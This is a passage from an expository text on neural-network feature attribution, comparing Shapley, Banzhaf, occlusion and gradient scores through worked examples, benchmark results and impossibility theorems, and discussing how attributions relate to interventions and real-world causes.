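This corresponds to equal surplus sharing, in which each worker gets their own earnings plus an equal part of the surplus. The Banzhaf values fall short of the total by 1.5, so each patch gains 0.375. The occlusion scores exceed it by 12, so each patch loses 3.

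| Scores | Raw | Multiplied by one factor | With an equal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 3.2, 2.4, 2.4, 0 | 5, 3, 3, −3 |
| Banzhaf | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 4.31, 1.85, 1.85, 0 | 3.875, 1.875, 1.875, 0.375 |

The ranking again stays the same, but patch D now has a nonzero score, although the network ignores it. With occlusion scores, D appears to count against the class as strongly as B and C count for it. In a photograph where most patches show background, most of the correction goes to the background. The result also depends on how we divide the image. If we cut D into two halves, each half gets 0.3 from the Banzhaf correction, so D's total rises from 0.375 to 0.6.

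Both repairs, multiplying the scores by a common factor and adding an equal correction to each, produce the right total and give interchangeable patches equal scores. Shapley proved that only his rule has these two properties and also satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom, so a repair that gives a different rule must violate one of the last two. Multiplication violates linearity, and the equal correction violates the null-player axiom.

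The equal correction gives the Shapley values when every patch's occlusion score has the same error. In the network 6X − Y − 3XY, the occlusion scores of 3 and −4 fall short of the total by 3. Adding 1.5 to each gives the Shapley values, 4.5 and −2.5. The correction works for every network with two patches because both occlusion scores contain the same interaction. It also works for the study-room network, where all three objects take part in the only interaction. Subtracting 4/3 from each of the scores 5, 2 and 2 gives the Shapley values, 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔. With a bystander such as D, the errors differ, so an equal correction does not give the Shapley values.

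In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) apply the equal correction to estimates of Shapley values and call it additive efficient normalisation. They train a second network, called an explainer, to produce the estimates for an image in a single pass. For each of many random sets of patches, they compare the sum of the explainer's estimates with the rise in output above the anchor value when only those patches are present, and they train the explainer to make the squared difference small on average. The method never draws the empty set or the full one. With four patches, it draws any particular set of one or three patches twice as often as any particular set of two.

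Among all attributions with the right total, the Shapley values make this average error smallest. Without the requirement on the total, other scores make it smaller still. For the four-patch network, a perfect explainer would then return about 2.85, 0.85, 0.85 and −1.15. These scores sum to 3.38, which is 4.62 below the right total. Dividing the shortfall equally adds about 1.15 to each score and gives exactly 4, 2, 2 and 0. Even D's score becomes correct, because leaving out the requirement had shifted all four scores by the same amount. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) also describes the training objective as biased and the correction as necessary.

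Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction brings estimates closer to the true Shapley values unless the estimates already sum to T. Because the true values sum to T, the average error can be calculated from the gap in the total. Subtracting this average from every estimate also subtracts it from every error, which lowers the sum of the squared errors whenever the average is not zero. One can apply the correction during training, after training, or both. The alternative is to add a penalty for the gap to the training objective, but this enforces the total only as the penalty becomes infinitely large.

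Multiplication has no such guarantee, although it sometimes does better. If we treat the Banzhaf values in the four-patch example as estimates of the Shapley values, their squared errors sum to 0.75. An equal correction lowers this sum to 0.19, and multiplication lowers it to 0.14. For the occlusion scores, the sum is 48 before correction, 12 after an equal correction and 0.96 after multiplication. But for the occlusion scores of the network 6X − Y − 3XY, an equal correction reduces the sum from 4.5 to zero, while multiplication raises it to 220.5.

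### Fitting the factor to observed changes

The third repair doesn't aim for the total at all. Instead, one removes various sets of pixels, records how the output changes, and chooses the factor that makes the scores predict these changes best. It builds on a measure that Yeh and colleagues call infidelity. For each removed set, the predicted change p is the sum of the scores in the set, and the observed change o is the drop in output. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between them:

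infidelity = mean of (p − o)²

The user chooses the distribution of removals over which the mean is taken. Yeh and colleagues also allow other changes, such as adding noise. For these, one multiplies each local score by the change in its pixel.

A method can have high infidelity only because its scores have the wrong scale. attribench, a software library for comparing attribution methods, therefore multiplies the scores by a factor β before it computes the error. Expanding the square gives

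mean of (βp − o)² = β² × mean(p²) − 2β × mean(po) + mean(o²)

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best factor:

β = mean(po) / mean(p²)

The error that remains is mean(o²) − mean(po)²/mean(p²). If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero, and attribench sets β to 0.

Suppose first that we always remove all the patches. Then p is the sum of the scores and o is the required total T, so β is T/p, the same factor as in the first repair. The remaining error is zero for every map whose scores don't sum to zero, including a map that gives all the credit to patch D. Yeh and colleagues prove the matching result for unscaled scores. With a single fixed change to the image, a map has the lowest possible infidelity if and only if it satisfies completeness.

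Removing a single patch at random gives a different result. The observed drops are 8, 6, 6 and 0, which equal the occlusion scores, so the factor for occlusion is 1 and the error is 0. For the Shapley values, mean(po) is (32 + 12 + 12 + 0)/4 = 14 and mean(p²) is (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6. The factor is 7/3, and the scaled scores are about 9.33, 4.67, 4.67 and 0. Three of them differ from the observed drops by 4/3, so the mean squared error is 4/3. Without the factor, it would be 12.

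The table also includes a case in which each patch independently has a 50% chance of removal. It gives the remaining error, with the fitted factor in brackets.

| Scores | All patches removed | One random patch removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley 4, 2, 2, 0 | 0 (1) | 1.33 (2.33) | 4.59 (1.36) |
| Occlusion 8, 6, 6, 0 | 0 (0.4) | 0 (1) | 4.63 (0.55) |
| Banzhaf 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0 (1.23) | 2.42 (2.75) | 4.81 (1.66) |
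| Equal 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 (1) | 9 (2.5) | 5.60 (1.41) |

The right factor for the Shapley values ranges from 1 to 2.33, depending on which patches one removes. The ranking of the methods also depends on this choice. With random sets of patches, the first three methods are almost tied, and even equal scores, which credit D as much as A, have only about a fifth more error than the Shapley values.

Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods minimise infidelity for different changes to the image. Plain gradients are best for a tiny change to one pixel, and occlusion scores are best for the removal of one pixel. Shapley values are best for the removal of random sets of pixels, weighted as in FastSHAP, provided the scores must also predict exactly the effect of removing all pixels, a case that has infinite weight in their formula. Occlusion scores and Shapley values therefore measure different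 things about the same network, and multiplying by a factor does not convert one into the other.

A fitted factor can also be negative, and attribench doesn't rule this out. For example, when one removes a random patch, the scores −4, −2, −2 and 0 get a factor of −7/3 and end up with the same error as the Shapley values, although all their non-zero signs are wrong. A correlation between predicted and observed changes would be negative, which would reveal the wrong signs. It also needs no normalisation factor, since multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. Ancona and colleagues use such a correlation in a test called sensitivity-n.

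Yeh and colleagues tested whether scores with low infidelity help people. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 16 participants had to work out from the explanations which half each network used. Participants were right 88 per cent of the time with scores that minimised infidelity for the removal of either half. With Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and smoothed gradients, they were right between 47 and 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The successful scores showed what happened when one half was removed, which matched the question participants had to answer. The study collected only 32 answers for each kind of explanation, so it can't show that lower infidelity helps people in general.

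### Normalised counterfactual frequency

The choice of normalisation also matters for scores that count how often a feature has to change. A counterfactual is an input close to the explained one for which the model makes a different decision. One can score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals in a collection that change it. These fractions can have almost any sum. For example, they sum to 3 if every counterfactual changes three features.

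In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) divide a total score of 1 equally among the features that changed in each counterfactual. Averaging these scores over the counterfactuals gives feature scores that also sum to 1. This is the right total if the model's output is its decision, which changes from 1 for the explained input to 0 for every counterfactual.

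Their toy example shows that these scores can still be wrong. The decision is positive if x₁ is 1 and either x₂ is 1 or both x₃ and x₄ are 1. All six features of the explained input are 1, and the counterfactual changes the first five to 0.

| Feature | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

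Both rows sum to 1. The Shapley values show that x₁ matters most and that x₅ doesn't matter, but the normalised frequencies give all five changed features the same score. A method for finding realistic counterfactuals may change x₅ only because x₅ usually changes with x₁.

Albini and colleagues prove that the two scores agree if every change in each counterfactual is necessary, so that undoing any one restores the original decision. In the toy example, this leaves three counterfactuals: changing x₁ alone, x₂ with x₃, or x₂ with x₄. (The paper lists x₁ with x₂, and x₁ with x₃ and x₄, but changing x₁ alone already reverses the decision.) They extend the result to Banzhaf values, but it holds in general only for normalised ones. If a counterfactual needs three changes, each of the three features has a raw Banzhaf value of ¼ instead of ⅓.

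Normalising each counterfactual separately can change the ranking of features, whereas multiplying all scores by the same factor cannot. Suppose one counterfactual changes only income, and two others each change age and three other features. Age changes in 2/3 of the counterfactuals and income in 1/3, so age ranks higher. After normalisation, income still scores 1/3, but age scores only 1/6. In experiments on three credit and income datasets, however, normalisation barely affected the rankings, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the raw and normalised scores. Removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals had a much larger effect, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.84.

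### Image benchmarks

If completeness made attributions more accurate, complete methods should do better in tests on real networks. Jethani and colleagues compared complete and incomplete methods on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They removed the highest-ranked patches first and measured how often a separately trained network still agreed with the original classifier, averaged over all the amounts removed. They also ran the reverse test, starting with no patches and adding the highest-ranked ones first. Lower scores are better for removal and higher ones for addition. The first KernelSHAP row replaces missing patches with zeros, and the second uses a network trained to predict the class from incomplete images.

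| Method | Complete | CIFAR-10, removal | CIFAR-10, addition | Imagenette, removal | Imagenette, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, uncorrected | No | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | No | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | Yes | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
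| KernelSHAP, trained network | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

On both datasets, the method that scored best on removal was incomplete and the one that scored best on addition was complete. Changing only how KernelSHAP handles missing patches improved its removal score on CIFAR-10 by 0.10, about the same as the gap between Integrated Gradients and uncorrected FastSHAP. The network used to measure the results was trained similarly to the one used for FastSHAP and the second KernelSHAP row, so the test may favour those two.

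Jethani and colleagues left out the equal correction in these image experiments and found that the explanations were still good. Their deletion test, like others, uses only the ranking of the scores, so correcting the finished scores or multiplying them by a positive factor could not have changed the results. Training the explainer with the correction might have produced a different ranking, but the image experiments didn't test this.

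Infidelity does depend on the size of the scores. Yeh and colleagues measured it by removing random squares from images, after multiplying gradients by each pixel's change from the anchor. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients and the incomplete gradient product had almost the same error (16.03 and 15.99), while KernelSHAP had a much lower one (5.78). On ImageNet, guided backpropagation, which is also incomplete, had a lower error (0.15) than Integrated Gradients (0.24). Scores optimised for removing squares had the lowest error on both datasets (2.27 and 0.04), as expected, since they minimise infidelity for this test.

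*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022), a larger comparison of many methods on eight image datasets, also found no simple ranking. Different measures of quality seemed to capture different properties, and results on one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are both designed to produce attributions with the right total, but DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values and takes more computation, didn't necessarily perform better.

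The way such comparisons combine pixel scores can undo the normalisation. For tests that remove whole segments of an image, Gevaert and colleagues give each segment the average score of its pixels, while Jethani and colleagues add up the scores within each patch. Only summing preserves completeness, and the two methods can rank segments differently. For example, a segment of 100 pixels scoring 0.02 each has a larger sum than a segment of 10 pixels scoring 0.1 each (2 against 1), but a smaller average.

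Schut and colleagues' deletion test and the transformer comparisons, all from 2026, show no consistent advantage for complete methods either. Sarpong and Commey's survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Multiplying a whole map by a positive factor can't reduce this disagreement, because it doesn't change any ranking.

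### What rescaling makes comparable

Once two sets of scores have the same unit and total, one can compare how they divide that total. In the four-patch example, A gets 50 per cent by Shapley value, 40 per cent by rescaled occlusion score and 54 per cent by rescaled Banzhaf value, so its share is fairly similar across the methods. Before rescaling, A's scores were 4, 8 and 3.5, and most of the difference came from how often each method counted the interaction. But A's rescaled occlusion score of 3.2 no longer matches the effect of blanking A, which lowers the output by 8.

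Whether this loss matters depends on what the scores are for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that one can read an attribution as a prediction of output changes, a ranking of features, or a way to select a few of them. They prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from tests that keep or delete only the selected features. They argue that the intended use has to determine which test is appropriate.

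Their main example is the notice that lenders in the United States must send to people whose credit applications they reject, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed listing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for a notice of fixed length, this choice also maximises a certain correlation between removing the listed factors and improving the applicant's score. Multiplying the Shapley values by a positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, would not change the notice. But a developer who wants to know how much of a logit came from one patch needs the total, and the answer will depend on which repair they choose.

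## Reading an attribution as the effect of changing pixels

A patch's attribution can differ from the amount the output falls when the patch is blanked, although it is natural to read it as a prediction of that fall. In the four-patch network, patch A has an attribution of 4, but blanking it lowers the output from 9 to 1, a fall of 8.

*Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a 2017 post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, also describes Integrated Gradients. In a note on the post, the editor presents attribution as causal inference and calls it far from obvious "even when the relationship between inputs and outputs is fully known". The effects of changing pixels are easy to observe but hard to summarize, because an image with n patches has 2ⁿ masked versions, each with its own output, and an attribution method has only n numbers to describe them.

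### The change that completeness covers

Completeness guarantees a correct prediction for one intervention. If we replace the whole image with the anchor input, the output falls by exactly the sum of the attributions. This prediction is not very useful, because anyone who checked the sum has already run the network on the anchor input.

For anything less than the whole image, the effect of a patch depends on the others. Adding patch A raises the output by 2 if B or C is missing and by 8 if both are there. Its Shapley value is an average of the two:

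4 = (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 8

Adding or removing A never changes the output by 4. Likewise, adding or removing B changes the output by either 0 or 6, never by its Shapley value of 2.

The average describes a randomised experiment in which we choose a number from 0 to 3 at random, make that many of the other patches present, also chosen at random, and then add A. Over many repetitions, adding A raises the output by 4 on average, although each repetition shows a rise of 2 or 8. This average is a legitimate causal quantity, but few people who look at a heatmap have this experiment in mind, and the average doesn't show how far the individual results lie from it.

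A second network, with output 1 + 4A + 2B + 2C, also gives 1 for the blank image and 9 for the full one, and it has the same Shapley values of 4, 2, 2 and 0. In this network, blanking A always lowers the output by 4. Someone who sees only the anchor value and the attributions can't tell which network produced them, and so can't tell whether blanking A will lower the output by 4 or 8.

Attributions for the second network can be read as the effects of changing pixels because the network has no interactions between patches, and this reading works only for such networks. Suppose that each patch has the same effect whatever else is in the image. If we build a masked image by adding patches to the blank image one at a time, each patch changes the output by its own fixed amount. The output for any masked image is therefore the anchor value plus the fixed amounts for the patches it contains, so the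 patches do not interact.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this into a series of requirements called sensitivity-n, one for each number of pixels n. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n pixels, the attributions sum to the drop in output when all n pixels are set to zero, their anchor. When n is the total number of pixels, the requirement is completeness. Occlusion scores satisfy it for n = 1 because each score is defined as the drop for one pixel.

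The table shows how well each method meets the requirement across the fifteen ways of blanking patches in the full four-patch image. For each method, it lists how many of the fifteen drops the scores predict exactly, and the correlation between predicted and actual drops.

| Patches blanked | Number of sets | Shapley, exact | Occlusion, exact | Shapley, correlation | Occlusion, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
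| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The occlusion scores give the exact effect of seven of the fifteen interventions and the Shapley values of only three, although only the Shapley values have the correct total. But occlusion's errors can be large. Blanking A and B together actually lowers the output by 8, while occlusion predicts a drop of 14 and the Shapley values predict a drop of 6.

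Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves as if it were on the task in question. Some of the methods don't need a condition this strict. For example, the output 4x − 4x² + y is not linear, but x and y don't interact, so Integrated Gradients and occlusion assign each input the change in output it causes alone, and both satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. The condition has to be stricter because the five methods include gradient × input. At x = 0.75, it gives x a score of −1.5, while returning x to zero lowers the output by 0.75.

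Since no method could pass for every n, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each of a thousand images, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual drops. They then averaged the correlations over the images, and repeated this for values of n up to about 80 per cent of the pixels. Occlusion did best for the smallest sets, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew, as in the table above. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better for large sets. On Inception V3, a large classifier of photographs, all the gradient-based methods predicted even the sign of an effect poorly. On a shallow network that judged whether film reviews were positive, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n, so each word seems to have contributed about the same regardless of the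 other words.

A test on one handwritten zero shows why the better method depends on how many pixels are removed. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time in order of score, the output fell faster with occlusion's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, and faster with Integrated Gradients' ranking after that. Their explanation is that removing a single pixel from the middle hardly matters while its neighbours are still there, but removing several together does.

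### Small changes and the sign of an attribution

Interactions are not the only obstacle. Take a network with a single pixel of brightness x, so there is nothing for it to interact with, and let the output be

f(x) = 4x − 4x²

Suppose a network's only input is one pixel with brightness x, and its output rises from 0 when the pixel is black (x = 0) to 1 at half brightness, then falls back to 0 when the pixel is white (x = 1). At x = 0.75 the output is 0.75, so with a black anchor every complete method gives the pixel an attribution of +0.75. Yet brightening the pixel to 0.8 lowers the output to 0.64.

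Three other networks show how little the attribution says about such a change.

| Output | At x = 0 | At x = 0.75 | Attribution | At x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x − 4x² | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| x | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1.5x up to x = 0.5, then constant | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 up to x = 0.5, then 4x − 4x² | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.64 |

In the first three rows the attribution is the same, but brightening the pixel lowers the output in one network, raises it in another and has no effect in the third. The first and last networks are identical for any brightness above 0.5, but their attributions have opposite signs.

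The same thing happens when the anchor is a whole population. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers a model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4 who wants to know how to change the score. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its square averages 13, and the Shapley value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the square averages 28 and the Shapley value is 28 − 16 = +12. In both cases, a small increase in x₂ lowers the score at a rate of 8 per unit, because the model and the person are the same.

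The same problem occurs outside neural networks. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies graphs of arguments that support or attack one another, and scores each argument for its part in making one conclusion stronger than another. Gradient scores always have the right sign for small changes in an argument's initial strength, whereas Shapley and removal scores can have the wrong one. But gradient scores can have the wrong sign for the effect of removing an argument. One argument had a positive gradient score, yet removing it widened the gap between the two conclusions.

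### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) generalises the single-pixel example to every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means, as usual, that the anchor value plus the attributions equals the model's output, and the anchor value here is the average output over a distribution of anchors. The proof requires linearity only for models that are sums of single-feature functions, where each feature must get the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

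Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near an input, for example whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. The user sees the attributions and applies some test, which can be any rule that turns them into the verdict "rises" or "falls". The rule may include an element of chance. Two numbers describe how good the test is:

- Sensitivity is the probability that the test correctly reports "rises", for whichever rising model in the class gives it the most trouble.
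- Specificity is the probability that it correctly reports "falls", for the most troublesome falling model.

(This sensitivity is the statistician's term and has no connection with sensitivity-n.) A user who ignores the attributions and says "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. According to the theorem, no test that uses the attributions can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

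The result rests on two assumptions. First, the class of models must include functions that have one shape near the input and another elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions are enough, so neural networks qualify, but linear models don't. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, and dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's change from the anchor gives the slope for that feature. Second, the anchors must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.

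The proof uses models without any interactions. Let the model be a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). By linearity, the attribution of feature j depends only on fⱼ. By completeness, it must be

fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the anchors

The average depends on how fⱼ behaves at the anchors, which can be far from the input. One can therefore fix any behaviour near the input and change fⱼ elsewhere until the attribution has any desired value. The last row of the table gives an example, in which the output for a black pixel is raised. In the same way, a rising model and a falling model can be given identical attributions. The test then returns "rises" with the same probability q for both, so its sensitivity can't exceed q and its specificity can't exceed 1 − q. Adding the two gives the bound.

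The argument does not require the two behaviours to be rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply it to algorithmic recourse, in which someone wants to know how to change their features to get a different decision, and to the search for spurious features, which the model should not be using. The third row of the table shows the problem for spurious features. Brightening or dimming the pixel slightly does not change the output, but the pixel has the same attribution as one that matters.

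Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution methods satisfying completeness and linearity can leave a user no better informed about a network's local behaviour than a coin toss would. Sarpong and Commey summarise this result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP each satisfy both of the theorem's requirements. Deng and colleagues find that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients also meet their three conditions for faithful attribution, which concern how a method divides independent effects and interactions. The theorem still applies to both methods, because its counterexamples have no interactions to divide.

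### From the worst case to trained networks

The bound concerns the worst models in a class, so it doesn't show how often training produces a network whose behaviour near an image differs so much from its behaviour at the anchor. Many functions wouldn't have this problem. For example, if brightening a pixel raised the output at every brightness, a positive attribution relative to black would correctly indicate the direction of the effect.

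Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks. On image datasets, all the attribution methods they tested, including those that are not complete, were close to chance at revealing local behaviour. These results make the theorem's warning more credible for ordinary image classifiers, but they also suggest that giving up completeness would not be enough to solve the problem. The proof uses completeness to tie an attribution to a distant anchor, but a method without that tie can be uninformative for other reasons.

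Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. Once the task is defined, they report, this direct approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For the single-pixel network, two extra runs at 0.7 and 0.8 show that the output falls with brightness around 0.75. The number of runs needed depends on how many such questions one has. A developer who suspects one particular patch needs only a handful. But a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two runs for each pixel would take about 100,000 runs, and these would still leave out the effects of changing pixels together.

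Defenders of additive attribution can reply that it was never meant to describe local behaviour. Ancona and colleagues reserve local scores, such as plain gradients, for finding out how to change an input to get a desired output. On this view, +0.75 is the right attribution for 4x − 4x² because the output is 0.75 higher than it would be for a black pixel, and a reader is mistaken only in using it to predict what brightening the pixel would do.

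The example in The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog post supports this reply. A network gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the class "fireboat", but multiplying the gradients by the pixel values and adding the products accounted for only 0.000046 of that score. The gradients were correct. The score hardly changed once the photograph had more than about a fifth of its normal brightness, so small changes to the original had almost no effect. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know which part of the photograph made the network recognise a fireboat. Comparing the photograph with a black image addresses that question much more closely.

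I think the reply successfully defends the number but not how people use it, because a heatmap doesn't show which comparison it is based on.

### Choosing the change first

One response is to let the user choose a change to the input and explain its effect. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides up the difference in output between an input and a chosen counterfactual. It splits each feature's change into small steps and treats the steps as players in a cooperative game. If the chosen change is to brighten the single pixel from 0.75 to 0.8, the total is −0.11, which correctly shows that brightening the pixel lowers the output.

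When several pixels change, their shares add up to the correct total, but a single share can differ from the effect of changing that part of the image alone. For example, blanking patches B and C in the full four-patch image lowers the output by 6. B and C each get a Shapley share of −3, but blanking either one alone also lowers the output by 6.

*VARSHAP* (2025) argues that the failures occur because SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on distant parts of the model. It proposes a local method, based on the variance of the predictions, that doesn't depend on a distant anchor. But the variance is the same whether the predictions rise or fall linearly with a feature at a given steepness, so it can show that a feature matters locally without showing whether to increase or decrease it.

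Fokkema (2023) proves that no single attribution method can in general be both recourse-sensitive and robust. Roughly, a recourse-sensitive attribution points towards a change that achieves what the user wants, and a robust one doesn't jump when the input changes slightly. These requirements conflict for the output 4x − 4x². To lower it by a small change, a user must dim the pixel if it is dark and brighten it if it is bright. A score that indicates the right direction is therefore negative at the dark end and positive at the bright end, so if it varies continuously, it is zero somewhere in between. There it indicates no direction, even though a change in either direction may work. Fokkema discusses returning a set of attributions instead of one as a possible solution.

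*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different choice, the one made in training between closely related features. If two features are almost interchangeable, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another run a network that relies on the second. The paper proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Averaging attributions over many networks makes them stable but leaves the related features tied. The result doesn't limit what interventions can reveal about any one network.

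### Interactions as causes

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its impossibility theorems with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which relies on functions with many linear pieces. It shows that one number per feature already fails for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the four-patch example, scores of 2 for the group containing only A and 6 for the group of A, B and C predict the output for all sixteen images.

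Ren and colleagues go further and call such group scores causal effects. In their account, a network that recognises birds may contain a pattern of forehead, eyes and beak, which affects the output only when all three are present. They measure these effects with Harsanyi dividends and draw them as a causal graph, in which pixels trigger patterns and the patterns' effects add up to the output.

The graph provably matches the network on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an image, but such a match is always possible because the graph has 2ⁿ possible patterns, one for each output it has to match. With four patches, for example, any list of sixteen numbers can be written in this form, even a random one. The more informative finding is that trained networks seem to need few patterns, usually fewer than 100 with noticeable effects, while a random list would need nearly all of them.

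Each effect does summarise the results of interventions. For A, B and C together, it is the output with all three, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the single patches, minus the anchor value:

9 − (3 + 3 + 1) + (3 + 1 + 1) − 1 = 6

Eight runs of the network are enough to check it. The 6 is a causal quantity in this limited sense. Unlike the Shapley values, it keeps information about which patches work together.

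An effect assigned to a pattern doesn't imply that the network contains a corresponding mechanism. Suppose a network outputs 6 when patch A, patch B or both are present, and 0 otherwise. The formula is 6A + 6B − 6AB, so the pattern "A and B" has an effect of −6. This term corrects for counting the same 6 twice, so the network need not contain anything that responds negatively to the two patches together.

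The patterns also depend on where one starts counting. Write a, b and c for the absence of A, B and C, so that a = 1 when A is blank. The original four-patch network then becomes

9 − 8a − 6b − 6c + 6ab + 6ac + 6bc − 6abc

This formula gives the same output for every image as 1 + 2A + 6ABC, but it has eight terms instead of three. Its single-patch terms are the negated occlusion scores, and it includes pairwise interactions that the first formula lacks. Ren and colleagues would prefer the first because it is simpler. In their example, w(p − 2)(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4, moving the anchor from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1 changes the joint effect of p and q from w to 6w. Each of these accounts correctly predicts the outputs for the masked images it covers, so we can't tell from the interventions alone which patterns are the network's own.

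### Sums that are exact by design

The causal reading is most likely to hold for networks built to add up their evidence. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a 17-layer image classifier by hand so that each logit is the number of pixels of one colour. Removing a pixel of that colour lowers the logit by 1, whatever the rest of the image contains. They set the weights themselves because training on artificial data doesn't guarantee that a network uses the intended features. One network they trained reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the image and ignoring those in the centre.

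Knowing each pixel's effect makes a method's errors visible. DeepSHAP correctly highlighted the coloured patches, but it gave positive scores to some of their pixels and negative scores to others, even when the pixels were close together and similar in colour. Pixels of the same colour have equal effects by design, so the mixed signs came from the method, not the network.

Language models contain a similar sum. In a transformer that generates text, each layer adds its output to a running total for each word or word fragment. After a final normalisation, a linear step converts the total into logits. With the normalisation's scale fixed at its value for the given text, the logit of a candidate next word is exactly the sum of one contribution from each component. This decomposition, called direct logit attribution, divides the logit among components of the network instead of pixels, and its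 anchor value is zero apart from any constants.

An exact sum doesn't predict what happens when a component is removed, because later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones. Suppose an early component contributes 4 to a logit and a later one contributes 1, for a total of 5. If the later component contributes 3 when the early one is missing, removing the early one lowers the logit from 5 to 3. The drop is 2, half the 4 attributed to the early component. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in trained language models and call it self-repair. Attribution can also understate the effect of removal. A component that contributes nothing directly may supply information that a later one needs, and removing it can then lower the logit a great deal.

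The attribution of 4 does equal the drop in the logit when one removes the early component's contribution to the final total but holds every later component at its original output. Attribution graphs, which trace a language model's output back through its internal features, rely on a similar restriction. They hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values, which makes the contributions add up. In an ordinary run, these values change along with everything else, so one has to test the graph's predictions by intervening in the full model.

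## Reading an attribution as a claim about causes in the world

Suppose the four-patch image is a photograph of a cow in a meadow, and the output is the logit for "cow". Patch A shows grass, B the cow's head, C its body, and D sky. The grass gets an attribution of 4, as much as B and C combined. This is reasonable as a statement about the network, but it doesn't mean that grass is half of what makes the animal a cow.

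### The network and the meadow

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* separates the algorithm from the world by giving every input two variables, the true feature of the object and the number that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but editing the image file changes only the second. The numbers plugged in cause the output, and explaining the algorithm requires no other causal knowledge. In the world, causation may run the other way. The cow is a cause of the brown pixels in B and C, and editing those pixels doesn't affect the cow.

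Attributions can't show what causes what in the world, even when they add up perfectly. Grass may attract cows, grazing cows may keep a meadow from turning into scrub, or a farmer may provide both. Suppose all three arrangements produce the same collection of photographs. Training on that collection then gives the same network in each case. The attributions depend only on the network, the explained photograph and the anchor, which are all unchanged, so they are 4, 2, 2 and 0 in all three cases.

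The attributions are still useful to a developer who worries that the network will miss cows on beaches. When the grass is blank and the whole cow is visible, the network outputs 1, the same as for an empty image. An ecologist can't use the attributions to learn why cows stand where they do.

### Setting a patch and observing it

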